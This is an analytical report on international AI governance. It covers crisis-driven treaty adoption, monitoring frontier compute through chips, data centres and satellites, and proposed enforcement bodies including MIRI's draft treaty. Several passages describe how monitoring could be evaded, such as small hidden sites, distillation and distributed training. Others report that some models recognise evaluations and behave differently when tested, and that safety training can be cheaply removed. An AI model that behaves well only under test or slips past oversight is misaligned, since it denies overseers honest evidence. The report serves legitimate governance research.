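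The numbers in this example are invented. A government is considering whether to let international inspectors into its data centres. It thinks it would lose 1,000 units in an AI catastrophe and that inspections would remove 40% of the risk. It would lose 20 units by admitting inspectors.

- Before a disaster, it puts the probability at 2%. The benefit is 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.4 = 8 units, so it refuses.
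- A disaster in another country leads it to raise its estimate to 10%. The benefit is now 0.10 × 1,000 × 0.4 = 40 units, so it agrees.

The government agrees to admit inspectors once its estimate of p, the probability of disaster, passes 5%. Only that estimate has changed, since inspection is no more effective than before and its drawbacks are no smaller. A country with a lead in AI has more to lose by admitting inspectors. If it stood to lose 100 units, it would agree only if it put the probability above 25%. A disaster that persuades most governments might therefore not persuade the leading country, whose agreement matters most.

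The model also explains why governments accept a duty to report accidents much more often than they accept foreign inspectors. C is low for reporting, so even a small rise in p can be enough to persuade them. Governments can act without a disaster if someone lowers C, as the NPT did by offering help with civilian nuclear energy.

Governments raise their estimates of the risk a lot after an accident, even one their experts had expected, which a perfectly rational government would not do. Alexandrova describes a common explanation. Leaders have limited attention and departing from the status quo takes effort, so they ignore a series of weak warnings and then overreact to a strong one. If that is right, their estimates will probably fall again as memories fade, and a treaty that takes five years to negotiate may not be ready until governments no longer want it.

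The model leaves out a good deal. Many people shape a government's decisions, and the companies that would bear the cost of inspections will lobby harder than members of the public, who would each gain only a little safety. The value of r also depends on which other governments join, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

### Chatham House's four conditions

Chatham House names four conditions that determine whether a crisis leads to effective rules. Leaders have to frame the event as a shared international danger, and someone with legitimate authority has to be able to act quickly. Legal mandates, forums or other ways to put decisions into effect have to exist already. The main players' incentives also have to stay aligned long enough for the reforms to last.

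| Condition | Financial crisis of 2007–08 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Officials understood how bank failures spread | Governments disputed the origin of the virus and blamed each other |
| Legitimate authority | Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers | The WHO was already weak and could not enforce anything |
| Existing pathways | The G20 and the Financial Stability Forum | International coordination did not work well enough |
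| Aligned incentives | Every major economy faced failing banks and frozen credit | Rich countries competed for vaccines |

Chatham House concludes from these cases that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but "rarely create them from scratch". The Basel Committee is only a partial exception, because it grew out of informal meetings. The pandemic study is consistent with Chatham House's conclusion, but it covered only organisations that already existed, so it cannot show how often a crisis produces a new one.

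The conditions are sensible, but three cases are too few to establish them, and aligned incentives are easy to identify once an agreement exists. The conditions also explain coordination better than enforcement. The financial crisis met all four, yet the international body it produced could not compel anyone. In the model, good framing raises p and existing institutions raise r, but neither changes C much, and C is what usually stops a powerful state from accepting inspection or punishment.

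### Why an AI disaster might not help

Governments that wait for a disaster assume they will still be able to act after it, which may be false for AI. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies of its weights have spread, and if people lost control of a very capable system, they might not regain it. Wilkinson and colleagues include loss of control among their possible crises. In the worst version, governments would be certain to grant the new power, but it would come too late to remove more than a tiny part of the risk. Smaller accidents will probably come first, but they may not alarm governments enough to prompt a treaty, or they may be too severe to leave time for one.

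Governments may also disagree about the cause. If a payment system collapsed, investigators might have to separate the effects of an AI model from those of old software, a human mistake and a hostile state. Private companies hold most of the information about how their models fail, as Chatham House notes, and they might face lawsuits if they shared it. A government that blames the accident on one careless bank has no reason to think inspections of AI developers would have prevented it. Birkland argues that large events become symbols that each side interprets to suit its own goals.

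If the harm fell mainly on one country, others would sympathise, as they did after Bhopal, without changing their view of their own risk. A rival might even see an advantage. For this reason, Chatham House thinks the most promising crises are those that hurt all the major powers about equally.

The most troubling possibility is that a disaster makes AI look more valuable. If an AI system disabled a country's power grid, generals elsewhere would learn that such an attack works. They might want the same weapon, or a better one for defence, and in either case their countries would give up more by accepting limits. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. A focusing event can therefore speed up a race as easily as stop one, and the formula allows for this because p and C can rise together.

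There may also be no single moment of alarm. Leicht argues that a wake-up call becomes less likely as officials get used to rapid progress in AI. Chatham House concedes that commitments on climate change have so far fallen short of the problem, despite its growing harms, and that the same could happen with AI.

Even if a disaster makes new rules possible, those rules may be bad. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because leaders set aside expert advice to satisfy a public that wanted Germany punished. Historians disagree about how much the treaty contributed to the collapse of German democracy, but writing a settlement in anger is still dangerous. Weaker states could also end up subject to rules they had little part in writing, as poorer countries did after the financial crisis.

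### Preparing in advance

Chatham House recommends doing as much of the work as possible before the disaster, by drafting "off-the-shelf" treaties. States would settle the scope and main obligations now and put the rest in modules, so that negotiators could choose the ones that suit the crisis. Its precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. An American-led draft existed for years before enough governments were willing to adopt it. This is good evidence that a ready text is valuable, but no disaster prompted the amendment's adoption.

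The paper also proposes agreed "red lines", meaning unacceptable risks or acts that would trigger emergency procedures. Governments would define in domestic law the conditions under which officials could demand data from companies or temporarily restrict an AI system, subject to court review. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in several countries, would get a formal role in a crisis. Joint investigations and practice exercises would help governments agree on what had happened.

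Chatham House says that states drafting a treaty can put off "complex questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty limitations" until they approve the treaty. This is a weakness of the approach, because the Baruch Plan broke down over questions of that kind and the Pandemic Agreement is stuck on one now.

Leicht thinks that building international institutions before governments want them is close to hopeless. The United States can regulate its own companies and needs little from anyone else. A Chinese proposal without American backing would probably fail, because countries that depend on American chips and models would be afraid to join. Smaller powers have neither the leverage nor the expertise to push the United States and China into an agreement. Real verification would mean giving outsiders access to secrets that both governments increasingly regard as strategic.

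Leicht's other argument is about timing. The European Union's AI Act began as a technical product-safety law. When AI became a major political subject, ministers and heads of government took over from the officials who had negotiated the early compromises. They had different priorities and little reason to trust what the officials had agreed, and the law almost failed. A treaty would take longer and involve more governments, so the same thing could happen to it several times.

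Leicht expects a series of narrow deals made in a hurry after particular scares. His model is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country and had Russian and Chinese support. He acknowledges that the agreement did not last.

That example also provides the best reply to him. The Iran deal depended on inspectors from the IAEA, which governments had created almost sixty years earlier. Without its trained staff, laboratories and accepted methods, the negotiators could have written the same limits but not checked them. The pandemic study supports the same conclusion, since the organisations that made most use of the crisis had large staffs. The EU did also pass its law.

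Leicht could answer that countries wanted the IAEA's help with nuclear energy long before anyone asked it to police Iran. An AI body that offered only inspections would attract few members, and a skilled staff would be no use without access. Later events give him some support. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the UN's new forum on AI is making progress but China also wants to build an alternative structure.

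The two sides agree on more than they appear to. Leicht also wants "workable proposals in the drawer", short enough for leaders to adopt at a late-night crisis meeting, and he wants more governments to understand AI before then. They mainly disagree about whether governments will commit to anything in advance.

A conditional promise has the best chance. In the illustration above, the government refuses inspectors while it puts the risk at 2%. It could still sensibly sign a treaty that admits them only after an agreed kind of disaster, because it expects that it would then put the risk at 10% and want them. A government that thinks such a disaster very unlikely should find the promise easy to make. Leicht lists conditional commitments among the measures he expects to fail, and he may be right, because a state can withdraw when the time comes or deny that the condition has been met. Drafters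 could make denial harder by naming the investigators in the treaty and giving them a right to the companies' records, but governments would have to agree to that before the disaster.

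## Could an international body monitor AI development?

A promise to limit AI is worth little if nobody can tell when a government breaks it. AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh, because governments worry mainly about what a model can do, and no instrument measures that from outside. Inspectors could count the chips, buildings and electricity that go into a model, check how its developer trained it, test the finished model and talk to the staff.

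### Chips

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could therefore follow every new chip from the factory to a data centre. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

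Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

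Knowing who owns AI chips does not always reveal who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google owns its chips but divides them between its AI laboratory and other businesses, so Epoch can only estimate that the laboratory used between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.) Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half the world's AI computing power, so most of the chips on an inspector's list would probably be used by other organizations.

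Smugglers also falsify paperwork. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months before American prosecutors broke it up in 2025. At tens of thousands of dollars each, that is several thousand chips.

A chip could help to prove its own location. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a method in which a trusted server sends the chip a coded request and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 km. A few dozen servers around the world would be enough, and would cost under $1 million over several years. The method only locates chips that reply, but inspectors would have a reason to visit if a registered chip did not.

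### Buildings and electricity

Thousands of chips running day and night produce a lot of heat, and the cooling equipment is often visible from space. Koopmanschap and Barten compared how sites of different sizes look from outside.

| Size of site, in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, odd on a building of 2,000 square metres |
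| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units, on a site that fits in a 12-metre container |

The limit of about 10 MW comes from a single study, in which a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the program was tested on buildings that nobody had tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to hide.

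Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can work out about a site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the whole site at 170 MW, with computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch's analysts judged that one building had started operating because its cooling-tower fans had left coloured streaks in a satellite image and cars were parked in front. The images could not show which chips were inside or how many, so the analysts estimated this from company statements, chip supplies and a report that racks in the area were about 76% full. An error in that report would make the estimate wrong too.

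Company statements need checking as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that announcements did not match images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee.

Electricity records can reveal a large, steady load, but Ansari points out that they cannot show whether it comes from AI training, climate simulation or financial modelling. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for the method. Small sites do not stand out, because millions of ordinary businesses draw about as much power as 100 AI chips.

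### What the chips are doing

After inspectors find a data centre, they still have to work out what it is used for. Ansari reports that programs can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but only in tests where the operator was cooperating. Researchers have not systematically tested these programs on an operator who disguises the work.

A stronger method would have the developer save copies of the model's weights at intervals during training. Inspectors could then rerun the training between two saved copies and check whether they get the same weights. Nobody has yet built a version that is both efficient and provably secure. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of everything that passes through the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors would not have to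 trust each chip. This would not help with undeclared data centres.

Developers can also keep to a limit on training runs while defeating its purpose. They can enlarge a model after its initial training, use a large model's answers to teach a small one (distillation), or let a finished model do more computing each time it answers. Epoch has estimated that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments, so a rule about final training runs would not have covered most of that computing.

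When a developer does not say how much computing it used, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the amount from the model's test scores, as its *Models over 1e25 FLOP* explains. This is sensible for a database but would be circular for a treaty, because governments want to count computing so that they do not have to rely on test scores.

### Tests and informants

Evaluations, which test what a finished model can do, come closest to measuring what governments care about, but they show only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) prefers a limit on training compute, which officials can apply before the model exists.

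Staff can tell inspectors things that sensors can't detect, such as why a company bought a second building. Informants exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme and Iran's plant at Natanz. But an informant may be mistaken or have a grudge, and a government can choose loyal staff and threaten the others. A secret project that needs a few dozen people is much less likely to leak than one that needs thousands.

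### How many chips does a training run need?

The size of a forbidden project decides how many of these methods would work on it. A simple formula gives the number of chips:

chips = training compute ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × time)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. A hypothetical training run of 10^26 FLOP lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. It uses chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of an H100, at 40% utilisation.

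10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

The site's 29,000 chips draw about 1 kW each, or 29 MW in total, so a satellite should find it. An inventory of chips would be a much weaker safeguard, because a 1% error in a world total of 20.2 million is about 200,000 chips, enough for seven runs of this size at once.

If better methods cut the compute needed for the same model by a factor of ten, the developer would need only 2,900 chips and 3 MW, and the site would look much like a hospital. Developers can also halve the number of chips by training for 200 days instead of 100, or split the work between sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections, though frontier models are far larger.

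In the same formula, the number of chips depends heavily on where a treaty sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten found proposed bans that start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, which corresponds to between 290 and 290,000 chips on the assumptions above.

Today's chips are faster. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so each is worth about 2.5 H100s. Chips also run roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 16-bit numbers assumed so far. A developer who can train entirely in 8-bit therefore gets about 5 × 10^15 operations a second from each chip and needs 5,800 chips for the original run. These match the computing power of 14,500 H100s, so at 1 kW per H100-equivalent the site draws about 14 MW.

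It is very uncertain how fast that number will fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. That estimate is based on the falling price of running models, excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, so it is only an indirect guide to training. For training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an American AI safety institute, estimates sixty times a year, based on the model that used the least training compute to reach each level of ability.

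| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed a year from now | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,800 | 14 MW |
| 3 times (*The Price of Progress*) | 1,900 | 5 MW |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 580 | 1.4 MW |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 96 | 0.2 MW |

All these estimates rest on limited data. Epoch's author admits that one of his earlier growth figures could be as much as nine times too high. But the conclusion does not depend on precise estimates. Even if efficiency only doubles, the site shrinks to 7 MW within a year, below the size that satellites reliably find.

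A small hidden site may do worse than the table suggests, because some of the measured gains come from distillation, which requires access to a stronger model. Other gains seem to grow with the size of the training run, so a small run would benefit less.

The compute used to train frontier language models, meanwhile, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which puts the largest known run, for the American model Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That run would need 29,000 of the faster chips and about 72 MW of power, which is hard to hide. An inspectorate could therefore hope to monitor the training of frontier models. But unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, the compute needed for a particular ability shrinks every year, so it could not expect to keep that ability out of reach for long.

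### Layers of checks

Since every method has a hole in it, the obvious answer is to use several at once. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out what such a combination would have to prove. They considered only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and broke the job into four claims that inspectors must confirm:

1. The developer really did the training, or other work, that it declared.
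2. That work followed the rules.
3. The declared data centres were not also doing something undeclared.
4. No large data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, are hidden.

Six sources of evidence could each help to confirm all four. One is security features built into the chips. Two rely on devices that inspectors attach from outside, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure things like power use. The remaining three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

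A cheat will look for the method least likely to be detected, so a monitoring scheme is about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors would catch a false declaration, a broken rule or an undeclared use of a known data centre 90% of the time, but would find a hidden data centre only 30% of the time. The cheat would then build a hidden data centre and face a 30% risk of being caught. Improving the other checks to 99% would not change that risk. Adding a second, independent way of finding hidden sites, also with a 30% chance of success, would raise it to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%.

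The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but they may not. For example, a government that frightens its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

Koopmanschap and Barten also expect monitoring to fail first at hidden sites. But they add that if governments tracked every new chip, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only when the treaty began, because no more could be diverted afterwards. The hidden chips would also become less useful as newer chips outperformed them, although more efficient training would counteract this.

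Much of the equipment an international body would need to monitor AI development does not exist yet. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and found that those most useful for a treaty were the least developed. Inspectors could already visit data centres and read cloud companies' billing records. Chips that securely count their own operations would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the chips would be common between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

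Ansari thinks designers should aim for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals do, because no chip can withstand tampering by a government that has it in a laboratory. That standard seems sensible, and cheaper to meet than making chips tamper-proof.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using video inspections of data centres and audits of cloud companies to enforce American export controls, partly as a trial for later international agreements. A buyer who refuses these checks can lose access to American chips, so exporters have some leverage that a treaty body would lack.

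### Borrowing from older inspectorates

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI version of each of 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to evaluate states. She discusses three in detail, one for each level of feasibility.

She rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible. The nuclear agency's version searches the web twice a day for material such as news, scientific papers and social media posts, and analysts then sort what it finds. An AI version could collect model releases, patents and chip shipments, and independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Epoch AI already does part of this. Its *Geopolitics of AI*, for example, includes customs data on chip imports.

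Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states tell the nuclear agency more than they must, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate. AI companies already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results, and they could add accidents and known cases of misuse. But a company can stop reporting whenever the information would embarrass it.

Krawec gives a low rating to a compulsory inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, down to the memory and cooling systems. The difficulty is political, since the operator presumably knows what it has bought but no international body has the power to demand the list. Unfortunately, this is also the tool most like the accounting that nuclear safeguards rely on, while the easy option covers only what somebody has published, deliberately or by mistake.

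Past arms control treaties offer some guidance on who should inspect AI development. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 such treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, an international institution supplied the inspectors in 47% of cases. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

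These figures favour an international staff that monitors continuously from a distance and visits when something looks wrong, but they show only what governments agreed to, not whether it worked. For any deal between the United States and China, it matters that all ten clauses in the data that forbid interference with spy satellites and similar national systems come from two-party treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. Including such clauses in an AI treaty with more parties would be new.

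Andersson Sundén and colleagues also list three places where the comparison with arms control is weak:

- **Dual use.** Sarin has no civilian purpose, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous, which is harder than identifying a substance.
- **Pay.** Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, and the companies would want to hire the good inspectors.
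- **Speed.** The chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, while AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months.

The point about dual use is somewhat overstated, since enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and phosgene is both a chemical weapon and an ingredient in making plastics. Inspectors cope because they can infer a good deal about the purpose from the quantity or the degree of enrichment, but AI has no equally reliable marker. Pay looks like the easiest of the three problems to fix if the money is available, but the chemical weapons inspectorate cannot currently pay for the staff it has.

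### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the ways they use that history do not require the two technologies to be alike. A nuclear method is worth knowing about even if it would fail for AI. The critics' technical objections are more serious for proposals to copy nuclear inspections.

The most familiar objection is that software is easy to copy. A trained model is a file, and a thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so inspectors can't keep count of the copies. They can monitor training instead, which for frontier models still takes a large building and several months. Serving a model to millions of people also takes thousands of chips. A small group running one stolen copy would escape detection, and Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may not need to run on a large scale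 to be dangerous. Monitoring would therefore have to be combined with good protection of the model's weights.

Open-weight models make monitoring harder still, because anyone may download them and nobody has to steal them. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted more than two million in 2025, and many run on home computers. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues removed a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Limits on compute would not catch a change that takes so little computation. Gomes proposes building safeguards into the hardware, so that chips record what they run and limit unapproved work, but he accepts that older chips are a problem. Owners of home computers also seem unlikely to adopt such safeguards voluntarily. A treaty could require tests before developers release the weights of future models, but this would not solve the problem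 for models already in circulation.

Critics also point out, correctly, that capability has no physical signature. But nuclear inspectors don't observe a government's intentions either. They measure material and infer what it could be used for. Compute can be measured for the same purpose, though the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling, which is a serious drawback. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose lowering the limit whenever a model matches an earlier score with less compute. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can adjust the threshold in the EU's AI Act without a full parliamentary vote. An international body would need a similar power, but a limit that drops every year would soon apply to universities and small firms.

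Inspections could also expose a frontier model's weights and training methods, which are worth a fortune. Baker and colleagues describe a digital equivalent of the covers that chemical plants put over their equipment. A testing program runs inside a secure computer that both sides have examined. The program has access to the model, but the inspectors receive only a short result such as "pass" or "fail". Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version with Anthropic. Ansari notes that the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 does not yet work across many chips at once, which frontier training requires. This looks like an engineering problem that money could solve, provided both sides trust whoever built the computer.

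The hardest objection to answer is that models, unlike uranium, can behave differently when they are tested. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that some recent models recognise evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to the weights and training records does not solve the problem. Rost's wider argument rests on six cases rated by one person, but the difficulty with testing does not depend on those ratings. Inspectors could compare test results with records of how the model behaves in ordinary use, and the layered checks could establish that the company released the same model it had submitted. These measures would catch a dishonest company, but they would not reliably catch a model that behaves well until the test is over.

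## What enforcement powers have been proposed for AI?

Early designs for an international AI body offered few ways to stop a forbidden training run once inspectors had found it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible institutions: a scientific panel, a standard-setting organisation, a partnership to share access to advanced models, and a joint safety research project. Only the standard-setter might also check compliance. Ho and colleagues expected monitoring between rival powers to be very difficult, and left open how to persuade governments to join. Later proposals include much stronger powers, the most extreme of which would let governments bomb a data centre.

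### An agency that controls access to chips

In mid-2023 academics, companies and world leaders called for an "IAEA for AI", mostly without explaining how it would work. Belfield (2024) supplies much of the missing detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each government would first require its own companies to notify it of any training run above about 10^26 FLOP, and might later require approval. An International AI Agency would then align national rules, check that governments apply them, and help members use AI for peaceful purposes. Inspections of data centres would come last. Belfield expects slow progress, since the IAEA was more than a decade old when it adopted its model inspection agreement for NPT members.

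The penalty would come from a second arrangement, the Secure Chips Agreement, under which chip-making countries would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to any country that did not meet the AI agency's standards. This resembles the NPT, which allows exports of nuclear material only to countries under IAEA safeguards. A country could regain access to chips by complying. The threat could be strong because chips go out of date within a few years and buyers need to replace them. Belfield also notes that each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

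The bargain is less generous than the NPT's, which offers countries help with nuclear energy. A country that can already buy chips freely would only keep that access, under new conditions.

Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. Relations with China are hostile, China objects to the existing export controls, and the allies fear Chinese espionage. The main threat, losing access to chips, would then have little effect on China, because American controls already deny it the best ones. Belfield replies that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access.

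### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, leaving national regulators to supervise companies. This arrangement resembles the aviation audits and money-laundering reviews. Other governments could penalize uncertified countries by banning imports of their goods if AI played a part in the supply chain.

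The scheme would not require a council to vote on each penalty or foreign inspectors to enter data centres. But a regulator can look competent on paper and still give way when its own government wants a model built quickly. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, not military projects. And companies now use AI in so much of their design work, logistics and administration that an import ban could cover most of a rich country's exports. Governments might impose such a ban on a small country, but they would hardly impose one on the United States or China.

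### A treaty with the power to use force

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, because it expects the result to be human extinction. Its proposed text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft divides training runs by size:

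- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, governments must report the run in advance to a new agency, which can refuse it, monitor it or order a pause. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal unless the agency's council makes an exception, for example for medical technology.

The top limit is below the amount of compute developers already use to train models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the plan from the same institute. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a larger one.

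The draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to move to a declared site under constant monitoring. It would also ban research that makes training more efficient, because developers could otherwise train powerful models on chips below the limit. To check compliance with this ban, the agency could interview researchers, place auditors in their organisations and track where people who once worked on banned subjects live and work.

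A 15-member Executive Council would run the agency. The five permanent members of the Security Council would each have a seat but no veto, and most decisions would need a simple majority. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes. A member with credible evidence of a violation could act before the Council decided, and the Council would review the action afterwards. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate.

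Countries that do not join get no AI chips and may face the same attacks. A member may leave with twelve months' notice, but in that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

The legal basis for the attacks is weak. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and few governments would accept that training a model is one. Countries can waive some of their own rights by joining a treaty, but that does not waive the rights of countries that never joined, and the Charter overrides other treaties where they conflict.

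Scher and colleagues replace the 15 seats with a council that starts with only two members, the United States and China. This is a more realistic view of who matters. It also restores the veto in practice, because neither country could outvote the other.

### Automatic triggers and obedient machines

A strong inspection right is useless if no government dares to invoke it, as with challenge inspections for chemical weapons, which have never been used. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose a three-layer inspectorate that could act without a government making an accusation. The first layer is a permanent network that would monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services, and collect data that operators volunteer. The second is site visits, either routine or prompted by a request or an unusual reading. The third is a right to make a challenge inspection automatically when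 the network detects a sufficiently unusual pattern of computing.

An automatic trigger for inspections would make it harder for a powerful ally to protect a suspect by discouraging accusations. Somebody would still have to decide how unusual activity must be to trigger an inspection. If the threshold were too low, inspectors would repeatedly visit harmless sites such as weather centres. The proposal covers inspection but leaves open who would declare a breach and what would follow.

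Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue for constraints that outsiders can verify and audit on how developers build and release frontier models. Rules about process may stay useful longer than limits on compute, because a duty such as testing a model before release still makes sense when training becomes ten times cheaper. Process rules also give auditors more to do, and an audit that finds problems changes little unless somebody acts on it.

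A more unusual idea is to make the AI itself obey treaties. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that governments could deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that follow instructions except where doing so would break a chosen treaty. Such an agent would refuse an official's order to attack another country's power grid if the treaty prohibited it. The government would remain legally responsible for what its agents did.

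This would enforce the rules before a breach, with no vote and no penalty. The paper deals only with agents that states deploy, so it does not cover a company's training run. Other governments would also need proof that the state was using the obedient agent, and that nobody had retrained it or kept a second one without the restriction. Getting that proof would require much of the intrusive monitoring that the idea is supposed to reduce. Some models behave differently when tested, so even an honest government might be wrong about its own agents.

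The table leaves out Martin and Kelly's model, which is about the kind of rule more than the institution behind it.

| Design | Who is bound | What it forbids | Who inspects | Who decides on a breach | Penalty | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency | Member states, probably American allies | Large training runs without the agreed safeguards | National regulators, and later the agency | Chip-exporting states, using the agency's findings | No advanced chips | No advanced chips |
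| Trager and colleagues' certification | States that seek a certificate, for civilian AI | Oversight below the international standard | National regulators; the new organisation checks the regulators | The organisation, by refusing a certificate | Import bans | The same import bans |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Member states | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that makes it easier | Agency staff | A majority of the Executive Council | Loss of hardware, sanctions, sabotage or force | No AI chips; sabotage or force |
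| Uppsala inspectorate | Member states | Whatever the treaty sets | Agency staff, alerted by sensors | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Treaty-following agents | States that deploy them | Whatever the chosen treaty prohibits | Other states would have to check the software | The agent, when it receives an instruction | None; the agent refuses | Unaffected |

### One breach under three designs

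In a hypothetical case, a permanent member of the Security Council joins the treaty and then secretly starts a 100-day training run at a military site. The run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as the largest known run so far. Under the assumptions used earlier, it needs 29,000 recent chips and 72 MW of power, so satellites should be able to find the building. Analysts notice it on day 30.

Belfield's agency finds no declaration for the site and asks to visit. The government refuses, and the agency reports that it can no longer vouch for the country. The exporters then stop selling the country advanced chips, which is the last step in the design. Nobody can take back the 29,000 chips already in the building, so the run finishes on day 100, and the country feels the penalty only when it needs replacements. That would be serious for Britain or France, which import their chips. If the country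 were the United States, its allies would have to withhold American-designed chips from the government that holds the arrangement together. China would probably never have joined.

Under the **Uppsala inspectorate**, the network may notice the site before day 30 if the site draws power from the public grid, though a military base with its own generators could avoid that form of detection. An anomaly triggers an inspection without a diplomat having to make an accusation. Inspectors reach the gate sooner than under either of the other designs, but the guards turn them away, and the proposal includes no further step.

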